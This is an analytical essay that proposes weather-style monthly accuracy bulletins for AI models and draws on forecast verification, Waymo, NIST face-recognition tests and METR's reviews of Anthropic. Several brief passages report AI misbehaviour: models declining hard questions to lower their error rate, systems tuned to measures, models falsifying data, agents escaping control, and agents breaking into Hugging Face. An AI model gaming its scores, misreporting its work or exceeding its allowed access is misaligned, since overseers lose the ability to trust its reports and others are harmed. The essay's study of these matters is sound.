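The National Hurricane Center can't leave an embarrassing forecast out of its average. The equivalent for an AI assistant is to give every request the same chance of being sampled, including requests that it refused or failed to finish. A developer needs to report refusals separately, because a model can lower its error rate by declining hard questions. OpenAI's samples of real ChatGPT conversations show that this kind of sampling is practical, although they left out business accounts and temporary chats. A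 developer that can't inspect some of its traffic can still publish the size of that share. Grading the sample is also feasible, since 10,000 answers at five minutes each take about 830 hours, or a month's work for five people.

The simplest reference is an old model that the developer keeps unchanged and runs on the same requests as the current one, as ECMWF does with a fixed version of its weather model. OpenAI has already rerun GPT-5.6 Sol beside a newer model. But ECMWF's fixed model starts each forecast from new observations, while an old language model's knowledge stops at its training date. The old model's errors will rise as the world changes, so the current model's skill will appear to grow even if the current model never improves. A search tool would help by giving the old model newer information. The developer could also replace the reference every year or two, and run the old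 and new references side by side for a few months.

A reliability diagram requires the assistant to state a probability with each answer. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were better calibrated than older ones, but on one of the two benchmarks their ratings were no better at separating successes from failures (resolution), and some recent models did worse. A developer can correct calibration afterwards but not resolution, so readers need the whole table, including the number of answers at each probability.

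Developers often replace a model within months, but a new version could have its own reliability table within weeks because AI systems can produce answers so quickly. The Philadelphia rain trial took two years to collect about 1,460 forecasts for its main table. An assistant that answers a million questions a day produces that many answers in about two minutes.

Developers publish system cards when they release a model. A monthly bulletin would use the same tables each time and describe the product people used that month. If a new version came out mid-month, the developer would mark the date and give the error rate for each version. Waymo's regular updates show that a company can keep to something close to a timetable.

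A developer could also set a goal for the year and report whether it met that goal, as the National Hurricane Center did when it missed both of its goals for 2025. The nearest AI case is OpenAI's report that its forecasts did no better than the previous model's rates. The record of tornado warnings shows that a single goal would be risky, so a developer with a goal for errors also needs one for refusals.

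### A model bulletin

The following bulletin is for an imaginary assistant, and all its numbers are invented.

**Accuracy bulletin for October, published 10 November**

| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Error rate** | 4% | 6% |
| Reference model's error rate on the same requests | 5% | 9% |
| **Skill** | 20% | 33% |
| Goal: error rate of 5% or less | Met | **Missed** |
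| Requests refused | 2% | 2% |
| Goal: refusals of 3% or less | Met | Met |
| Sampled answers that graders could not judge | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| Traffic left out (business accounts and private chats) | 35% | 34% |

| Stated chance of error, October | Answers | Wrong | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 2% | 3,000 | 180 | 6% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
| 40% | 500 | 220 | 44% |

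*Definition:* An error is a factual mistake that could change what the user does. Two people grade each answer under rules dated 1 January.

*Reference:* The reference model is the version from January of last year, with the current search tool.

*Version change:* A new version replaced the old one on 16 October. The error rate was 6.1% before the change and 5.9% after it.

*Correction:* The September bulletin gave an error rate of 3.9%. Graders had misread ten answers.

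The assistant made half as many errors again in October as in September, and the developer missed its goal. But the reference model's error rate rose even more, so the October requests were probably harder. The two skill scores are

$$\frac{5-4}{5}=20\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{9-6}{9}=33\%$$

The rise in errors is far too large to be due to chance, which would typically change each error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The rise in skill is less certain, because chance would typically change each skill score by three to five points.

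A developer that published only skill scores could present October as its best month, even though users received more wrong answers. If it published only error rates, readers would probably blame the new version released that month, although it did slightly better than the old one.

### When an answer is worth checking

The cost-loss rule for deciding when to carry an umbrella also works for deciding when to check an AI answer. A user should check if the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds the cost of checking divided by the loss from a mistake. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, the Centre explored the rule in the late 1990s as an introduction to ensemble forecasts, whose usual scores many users found hard to understand.

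Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and an unnoticed mistake wastes thirty. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of a mistake is above 1/30, or 3.3%. Accepting an answer unchecked loses three minutes on average if it has a 10% chance of being wrong, but only 18 seconds if the chance is 1%.

Some users will know only the overall error rate. If a mistake wastes 20 minutes of their time, their threshold for checking answers is 5%. They should have accepted the imaginary assistant's answers in September, when 4% were wrong, and checked all of them in October, when 6% were, even though its skill had risen.

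Stated probabilities let a user check only the answers more likely to be wrong, but poor calibration reduces the benefit. The table shows how much time a user would lose over 1,000 October answers if each mistake took thirty minutes.

| What the user checks | Checks | Mistakes missed | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Answers with a stated chance above 3.3% | 200 | 23 | 890 |
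| Answers with an observed frequency above 3.3% | 500 | 5 | 650 |

The assistant gave a 2% chance of error for 300 of these answers, so the user accepted them, but 18 (6%) were wrong. Those mistakes took up 540 minutes of the user's time, while checking all 300 answers would have taken 300 minutes. The user therefore lost 240 minutes because of poor calibration.

ECMWF also measures a forecast's value to a particular user, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1 and the best fixed policy scores 0. Here the best fixed policy is to check everything, which takes 1,000 minutes. A user who knew which 60 answers were wrong would need only 60 minutes. The stated probabilities score (1,000 − 890)/(1,000 − 60), or 0.12, and the corrected ones score 0.37. If the score were negative, the user would do better with the fixed policy.

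The user can lower the threshold to 2% without waiting for the developer to fix the calibration, because the bulletin shows that answers with a stated chance of 2% are worth checking. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a method that finds the best threshold for each user of a weather forecast, whatever the quality of the probabilities. This fault doesn't harm other users. If a mistake wastes only five minutes, the threshold is 20%, and both 2% and 6% are well below it.

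These sums assume that checks find every mistake and that people follow the rule. If checks find only half the mistakes, the threshold doubles to 6.7%. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, include the probability that a user acts on a warning. If the user in the example checked only a random half of the 500 answers worth checking, the total would be 1,225 minutes, more than if the user checked everything. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* also allows for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. That could easily happen with an AI assistant, because nine out of ten checks on answers with a 10% chance of error would find nothing wrong.

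### The public tests of face-recognition software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests two main kinds of face-recognition software. One-to-one software decides whether two photos show the same person, for example at a passport gate. One-to-many software searches a database for the person in a photo. NIST used to run its tests every two to four years. In 2017, after companies asked for more frequent tests, it began accepting one-to-one software at any time, as Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) explains. By early 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

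Entry to NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test is voluntary and open to companies, universities and research institutes, though most of the one-to-many entries came from commercial suppliers, according to NIST (2020). Under the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), nobody can take part anonymously, NIST publishes all results under the entrants' names, and a company can withdraw only before NIST receives its software. A company therefore can't see its score before deciding whether to appear in the results, whereas weather companies that commission comparisons of their own forecasts can.

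NIST runs developers' face recognition software on its own computers, using photos that the developers can't see. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that a developer may usually submit once every four months, partly to limit how closely it can tune its software to the test. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of that developer's tests. NIST republishes the report whenever a new algorithm finishes the test, and keeps the old reports online.

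Face-recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. As with tornado warnings, a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same rate of false matches, then compares the misses, so a developer can't improve its ranking just by moving the threshold. For example, at a threshold that matched one in a million pairs of different people, an algorithm from the company Iris ID missed 1.08% of pairs of border photos of the same person.

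An average can hide large differences between groups, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives each algorithm's best and worst false-match rates by age, sex and region of birth. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, shows that among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm using the same threshold for everyone wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the September 2026 results still showed differences between groups.

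### What the face-recognition scores leave out

Facial recognition test scores are a poor guide to how well the technology works on the street. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches among 12 million police mugshots. Accuracy falls sharply when the photos are less controlled. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) cites an independent review that could confirm only 8 of 42 matches from live trials by London's Metropolitan Police. Oosto, a supplier, has also complained that the main test doesn't suit video surveillance. NIST's current list includes a separate test of faces in video.

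The 99.9% figure also covers only people who are in the database. If software with a false-match rate of one in a million compares a stranger's photo with 12 million others, it will produce about 12 false matches. Operators can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but then they will miss more genuine ones.

Similarity scores aren't probabilities, so nobody can draw a reliability diagram directly from them. One developer's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 19,000, and no standard defines a strong match. The National Academies warn that operators sometimes interpret the scores as probabilities, which can bias the people who review the photos.

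The record also has gaps. NIST doesn't normally post results for software that crashes or runs too slowly. Entrants don't have to sell what they submit, so a top-ranked algorithm may be a prototype that nobody can buy. In October 2026, NIST set a minimum one-to-one accuracy for newcomers to the one-to-many test, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The change probably saves testing time, but newcomers that miss the minimum will no longer have a published one-to-many score.

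Another drawback of unchanged tests is that they stop distinguishing between entrants when the technology improves quickly. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the leading algorithms' scores on the established tests are converging, and that competition is moving to difficult photos, differences between groups and performance in use. A public scoreboard needs to add new tests before the old ones stop being informative, and keep the old ones long enough to show progress.

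### Practices that need an outside body

Test questions would be hard to keep secret in a language-model version of the NIST tests. Face-recognition developers give NIST a program to run, but many leading language models run only on computers their developers control, so the developer can see the questions and may recognise the tester's account. A testing body would need new questions each time, accounts that look like any other user's, or a copy of the model on its own machines. Questions about future events, as in ForecastBench, largely avoid the problem.

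A homogeneous comparison also requires every model to answer the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models this way, using 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking misbehaviour in invented conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. However, Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality rather than dangerous behaviour. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outside body would have to collect newer and longer conversations, with the users' consent, and keep replacing them.

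Agreeing on shared definitions would probably be cheaper than running shared tests. Global weather centres already score their own forecasts under WMO's rules. If each AI company defines "major error" for itself, nobody can compare a 4% error rate at one company with 6% at another. An outside body could set the definition, the sampling method and the reference model, and require companies to list any departures from the rules. AI companies compete for customers more directly than public weather centres do, so an auditor should also regrade some answers.

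A public archive is the hardest of these practices to copy, because the cases are private conversations. Waymo can list every crash, but an AI developer can't publish every wrong answer about a user's health. It could publish counts of wrong answers by subject and month, along with complete answers to public prompts. An outside body could examine a sample of the private cases under confidentiality rules. Canmetin and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for face recognition, in which researchers would get secure access to data from real use.

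### What does not transfer

A weather service can compare this year's errors with those of 1990 because the atmosphere behaves in much the same way. People's use of AI changes much faster. As models improve, users give them longer and harder tasks, so an error rate could stay at 5% for years while the models got far better. A reference model can correct for this over months but not over decades, because an old enough model would fail at almost everything, and every newer model would appear highly skilled by comparison.

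People also change how they use an assistant in response to its answers and published scores. If a bulletin showed many errors about tax, cautious users would take their tax questions elsewhere, and the overall error rate would fall without any improvement in the model. A user who suspects a mistake may ask again in different words, so one difficult problem can enter the sample several times. Developers can't remove these distortions, but they can reduce them by reporting each subject separately and counting only one answer per conversation.

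Some advice can't be checked once the user follows it. If an assistant predicts that a business plan will fail and the user abandons the plan, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction. The developer can only exclude such answers from its reliability statistics and publish how many it excluded.

### Proposals and objections

Rabanser and colleagues want developers to publish measures of reliability alongside accuracy, using standard tests repeated as conditions change. They take their model from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can be disastrous. An organisation could require minimum scores before moving an agent from a trial to real work, and set higher ones for agents that act without human review. Success on 90% of tasks may be acceptable for a coding assistant if a programmer reviews its suggestions, but not for an agent that pays refunds by itself.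 This fits the cost-loss rule, since the user can't check the agent's action before it takes effect.

In the paper's results, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from one run to the next. This counts against the objection that separate measures will become redundant as models grow more capable. Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. For example, someone who asks for five opening paragraphs doesn't want the same one five times. Rabanser and colleagues partly accept this, and suggest that people judging creative work can leave out the measure of whether an agent follows similar steps.

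They also warn that developers could tune their systems to the measures without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. An agent can also be perfectly consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, ask AI companies to check public conversation sets against their private records. They also call for newer sets that include tool use and long tasks. Outsiders could then run realistic tests themselves, though they would still have to trust the companies on how well the public conversations match real use.

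Canmetin and colleagues suggest accuracy thresholds for high-stakes uses of face recognition, possibly with legal force. The ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group, objects to relying only on test scores because they can hide deeper problems and make the technology seem safer than it is in practice. This is a strong objection to a single pass mark, since a police force could buy software that had passed and then use it on blurred photos. The objection is weaker against regular reports on real use, which would include the blurred photos as long as somebody recorded whether each match was right.

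## Why AI developers do not publish comparable records

An AI developer could produce most of a weather-style bulletin with the data and staff it already has. Developers may not do so because answers are hard to mark, a published error rate might help competitors, secrecy or privacy might prevent it, or nobody is in a position to demand it. Weather companies, Waymo and OpenAI each faced some of these obstacles but not others, so comparing them is a rough test of these explanations. Technical problems explain fairly well why two companies' error rates would be hard to compare, but not why a company doesn't publish its own rate every month. Commercial motives explain that better, although most of the evidence for them is indirect.

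### Disputed answers

Scoring an AI system requires knowing the right answers, and experts sometimes get them wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer was right every time. After the final runs, they also found that two questions hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so they changed the answer key to accept the agents' choices.

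Other physics tests have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) calls some evaluations "broken" after experts regraded them.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that a model's mistakes never match them. If the model gets 30% of the questions wrong, about 9% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. If it gets 2% wrong, about two thirds of them are, so the published error rate mostly measures the quality of the marking.

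Rechecking can also bias a model's score. If experts recheck only the answers they marked wrong, the score can only rise, because nobody re-examines an answer that matches a faulty key. The risk was small in the physics test, where the answers were numbers that an agent was unlikely to get by chance.

The same difficulty arises in ordinary use, where reference answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of good reference answers as a barrier to monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops that the US standards institute NIST held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

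This would make a record imperfect, but it doesn't explain why developers don't publish one. The National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts against imperfect estimates of storm positions, and OpenAI's forecasting study relied on an imperfect AI grader. Ordinary factual mistakes are usually much easier to judge than research physics, so a developer could accept similar flaws when grading them and publish corrections when the answer key turns out to be wrong.

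### Different users and changing products

A weather office knows how many forecasts it has made, but an AI developer could count claims, replies, conversations or completed tasks, and each would give a different error rate. Forecast verifiers have dealt with the problem of choosing what to count since FitzRoy's storm warnings, and a developer only has to choose one unit and use it consistently.

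Comparing companies is harder because their users ask for different things. Suppose two equally good assistants each get 2% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones wrong. If three quarters of one company's requests are easy, its overall error rate is 4%. If half of the other company's requests are easy, its rate is 6%. A buyer who saw only those two figures would think the second assistant was worse. Participants in the NIST workshops similarly complained that measures designed for one use rarely suit another.

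Developers also can't see everything their models do. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a developer knows how people use its model in another company's product only if that company monitors the use and shares what it learns. A record of one chatbot would therefore leave out part of the model's use.

Products change constantly, which is a reason to publish more often. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single OpenAI model was in service than it did from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of this variation was probably chance, because a misbehaviour that occurs in 16 of every 100,000 replies would appear only about 32 times in a sample of 200,000, and fewer times in any one week. OpenAI had also changed the standing instructions it gives the models. If the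 remaining variation is real, a system card published at release can be out of date within weeks, and only a regular series of reports would show the change.

Cost could deter a small company. Workshop participants described thorough monitoring as expensive, especially when people have to check long tasks. But the largest developers could easily afford to grade a monthly sample of ordinary answers.

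### What a published error rate could cost a company

Commercial weather forecasting is the best test of the technical explanation. The Weather Channel and the National Weather Service forecast the same rain and could check their forecasts against the same gauges. The National Weather Service routinely published its scores, while The Weather Channel didn't archive its forecasts, and outside researchers had to discover its "wet bias". The difficulty of verification can't explain this difference. Weather companies later published comparisons, mainly ones in which they ranked first.

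AI developers have a similar incentive not to publish their error rates. If one company publishes an error rate of 6% and its rivals publish nothing, the rivals can quote the 6% in their sales material. A participant in the NIST workshops said that some organisations have reasons to withhold information that is "socially useful, but personally disfavorable". The participants were anonymous, so the remark can't be attributed to a particular developer. Developers may avoid publishing error rates for fear of losing customers, but this is an inference from their incentives.

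According to a standard economic argument, such silence shouldn't last. Suppose three companies have error rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and buyers assume that each silent company has the average rate of all the silent companies, which is 6% at first. The best company gains by publishing its 3%. The average for the other two is then 7.5%, so the second company gains by publishing its 5%. Buyers can then tell that the last company is the worst.

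The argument fails if buyers can't trust or compare the figures. A company that defines "error" narrowly could also announce 3%, so the honest company would gain little from its better record. Common definitions would therefore change the commercial incentive to publish, as well as make the figures easier to read. Buyers also have to care about monitoring, since, as one workshop participant said, they otherwise have no reason to pay for it.

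Waymo is a counterexample, a private company that publishes a failure rate several times a year. It differs from a developer of language models in that other people can see its crashes, the law requires it to report them, and its safety record compares very favourably with that of human drivers.

Its competitors' crashes are just as visible, and they have to file the same federal reports, but they don't publish their mileage voluntarily. Visibility and compulsory reports therefore aren't enough to make a company publish a rate. Having a favourable comparison to publish probably matters, though nobody outside the other companies can tell whether their rates are bad.

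Weather services can look good by comparing their forecasts with a reference forecast, but AI developers have no equally favorable baseline. Nobody knows how often people make mistakes when answering the same mix of requests, so buyers would compare each model with its rivals, and every developer except the top one would look worse than a competitor.

OpenAI's researchers published the failures as well as the successes from their forecasting study, which shows that companies don't always hide bad news. Publishing the failures probably did the company little commercial harm, however, because no competitor had published a comparable figure and the study tested a new method instead of ranking products.

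### Secrets that could help other developers

Anthropic has given an unusually clear public reason for withholding evidence. From August to October 2026, it gave internal data to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

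METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But readers can't check much of the reasoning behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the main benchmark analysis gave a speedup of 1.9 times, and that different assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence the public can't see. It said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

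Anthropic accepts this criticism. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a House of Commons committee, White (2026) refused the committee's request for the full report. White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

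Safety is a credible reason to withhold details of how a company trains its models. Those details could help a competitor catch up, and anyone who fears a race between AI companies might want to keep them secret. Anthropic's redaction of these details also protects its business, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Commercial confidentiality is a much weaker reason for withholding an error rate than for withholding a detailed list of what customers ask. A competitor would learn something from the list but very little from a monthly percentage, because it can already buy access to a released model, ask it thousands of questions and count the mistakes.

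Secrecy also varies with the subject. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes.

### Privacy and liability

Privacy is a good reason not to publish conversations. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Removing names isn't always enough, because the time and details of an incident can identify the user.

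Privacy explains why outsiders can't have an archive like the National Hurricane Center's, but it doesn't explain why they can't have a monthly error rate, since nobody can tell from an error rate what any particular person asked. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information automatically before they analysed the conversations, and published only overall rates and statistical comparisons.

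Liability could also deter developers from publishing, because a customer who lost money through a wrong answer might cite a published error rate as proof that the company knew of the problem. There is little evidence that this worries developers. The research on legal exposure that Rao and colleagues cite concerns disclosures about data, not error rates. Waymo publishes a list of crashes that injured people, which seems at least as risky in court as a percentage of wrong answers. A published rate might even help a developer show that it had warned its customers.

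### No body that can require a record

Weather services publish comparable records partly because the legislatures and member states that fund them can require it. The services also need each other's observations, which gave them a reason to agree on common rules. AI companies don't need their competitors' failure records to run their own products.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee good verification, as the US Signal Service's uninformative success rates showed. It isn't essential either, since NIST's face-recognition tests produce comparable records in a commercial field. Companies probably enter those tests because customers look at the results.

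For language models, no outside body holds the developers' logs or sets common rules for error rates. Even reports of individual failures are scattered. Rao and colleagues found that people were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, and that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. Workshop participants added that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A collection built from news coverage can show that a failure happened, but which failures it includes depends on what journalists found interesting.

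Governments can test models, but often only with the developer's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September 2026. In December a minister told Parliament that the UK's AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before release, and that it would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). The exchange doesn't indicate whether the standards will cover ordinary mistakes.

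### Mistakes that users can't see

Anyone can see whether it rained, but people often ask an AI system a question because they don't know the answer. A confidently stated mistake about tax law may go unnoticed for months, or the user may never connect it with the loss it caused. Users are therefore less likely to complain about a high error rate, and the company is under less pressure to explain it.

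Seeing individual outcomes doesn't reveal a forecaster's record, however. A viewer of The Weather Channel could notice one dry day after a 20% forecast, but somebody had to collect thousands of cases to find the bias in the channel's forecasts. Weather has the important advantage that an outsider can do this easily with public observations. Many of an AI system's answers to research physics questions would each take an expert a working day to check.

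User complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample. Participants in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys, and most of those who replied to be unhappy. A developer that counted complaints could overestimate how often obvious failures occur and miss wrong answers that users found convincing.

### How much developers already disclose

Developers can fairly reply that they already publish a lot. System cards report cases of models falsifying data, successful attacks, and measures on which a new model did worse than an old one. Few commercial weather companies have voluntarily published anything so unflattering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also worked with METR on trial risk assessments.

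AI developers could also argue that rare catastrophic failures matter more than the ordinary error rate, and that a sample of ordinary conversations can easily miss them. A company with limited staff might reasonably spend more time looking for such failures than counting routine errors such as wrong dates.

This is a strong answer to the charge that developers are simply secretive, but it leaves most users without the figure they need to decide when to check an answer. More disclosure also doesn't guarantee better evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

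### Could regular scores do harm?

A regular score could mislead people even if the developer calculated it honestly. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the danger of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. The tornado-warning goals carry this risk. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to find.

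The streetlight effect could be serious for an AI assistant. Suppose that graders can judge 80% of its answers and find errors in 4% of those. If 25% of the remaining answers are also wrong, the overall error rate is

$$0.8\times4\%+0.2\times25\%=8.2\%$$

or about twice the published rate. A developer can reduce the danger by stating how many answers the graders couldn't judge. But a careful reader would then know only that the overall rate is somewhere between 3.2% and 23.2%, depending on how many of those answers are wrong.

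These are better reasons to publish several measures and state what they leave out than to publish nothing, because developers already advertise benchmark scores with the same faults. The risk of gaming also depends on who grades the answers. A developer that wrote the rules, chose the sample and marked the answers could improve its rate in many small ways that no outsider would notice.

### What has led companies to disclose more

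Law has had the clearest effect, because federal rules gave outsiders a count of driverless-car crashes. Like those rules, the new AI laws require incident reports but not the usage figures needed to calculate a rate. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the government in September 2026 to ask whether its reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

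**Procurement** has had less visible results. Rao and colleagues note that US government guidance on federal agencies' use of AI refers to continuous monitoring. An agency that must monitor a product has reason to demand failure data from the supplier, but it could keep the data to itself. NIST's face-recognition tests suggest that buyers have more influence when they can all see the same results.

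Insurers have helped to check Waymo's crash rate because they hold claims records and pay for crashes. A wrong answer from a chatbot seldom leads to an insurance claim, so insurers would have much less data for checking chatbots' reliability.

Competition encourages companies to publish comparisons they win, but Waymo's competitors haven't followed its example of releasing mileage. If other AI companies checked public conversations against private records, as OpenAI's researchers have asked, outsiders could compare models with more confidence.

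Outside testers have recently changed what the public knows about Anthropic. In a public report in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in a private version of the report the company put its central estimate just below 2 but considered a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

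METR's agreement with Anthropic made this correction possible. Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether the missing material affected the findings. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and METR receives free access to models from the companies it assesses.

A legislature may have more leverage. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, replied to Anthropic's refusal the same day, 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that the company might have good reason not to publish the redacted evidence, but argued that it could still show the evidence to the committee in confidence. The committee has asked for a copy by 11 December.
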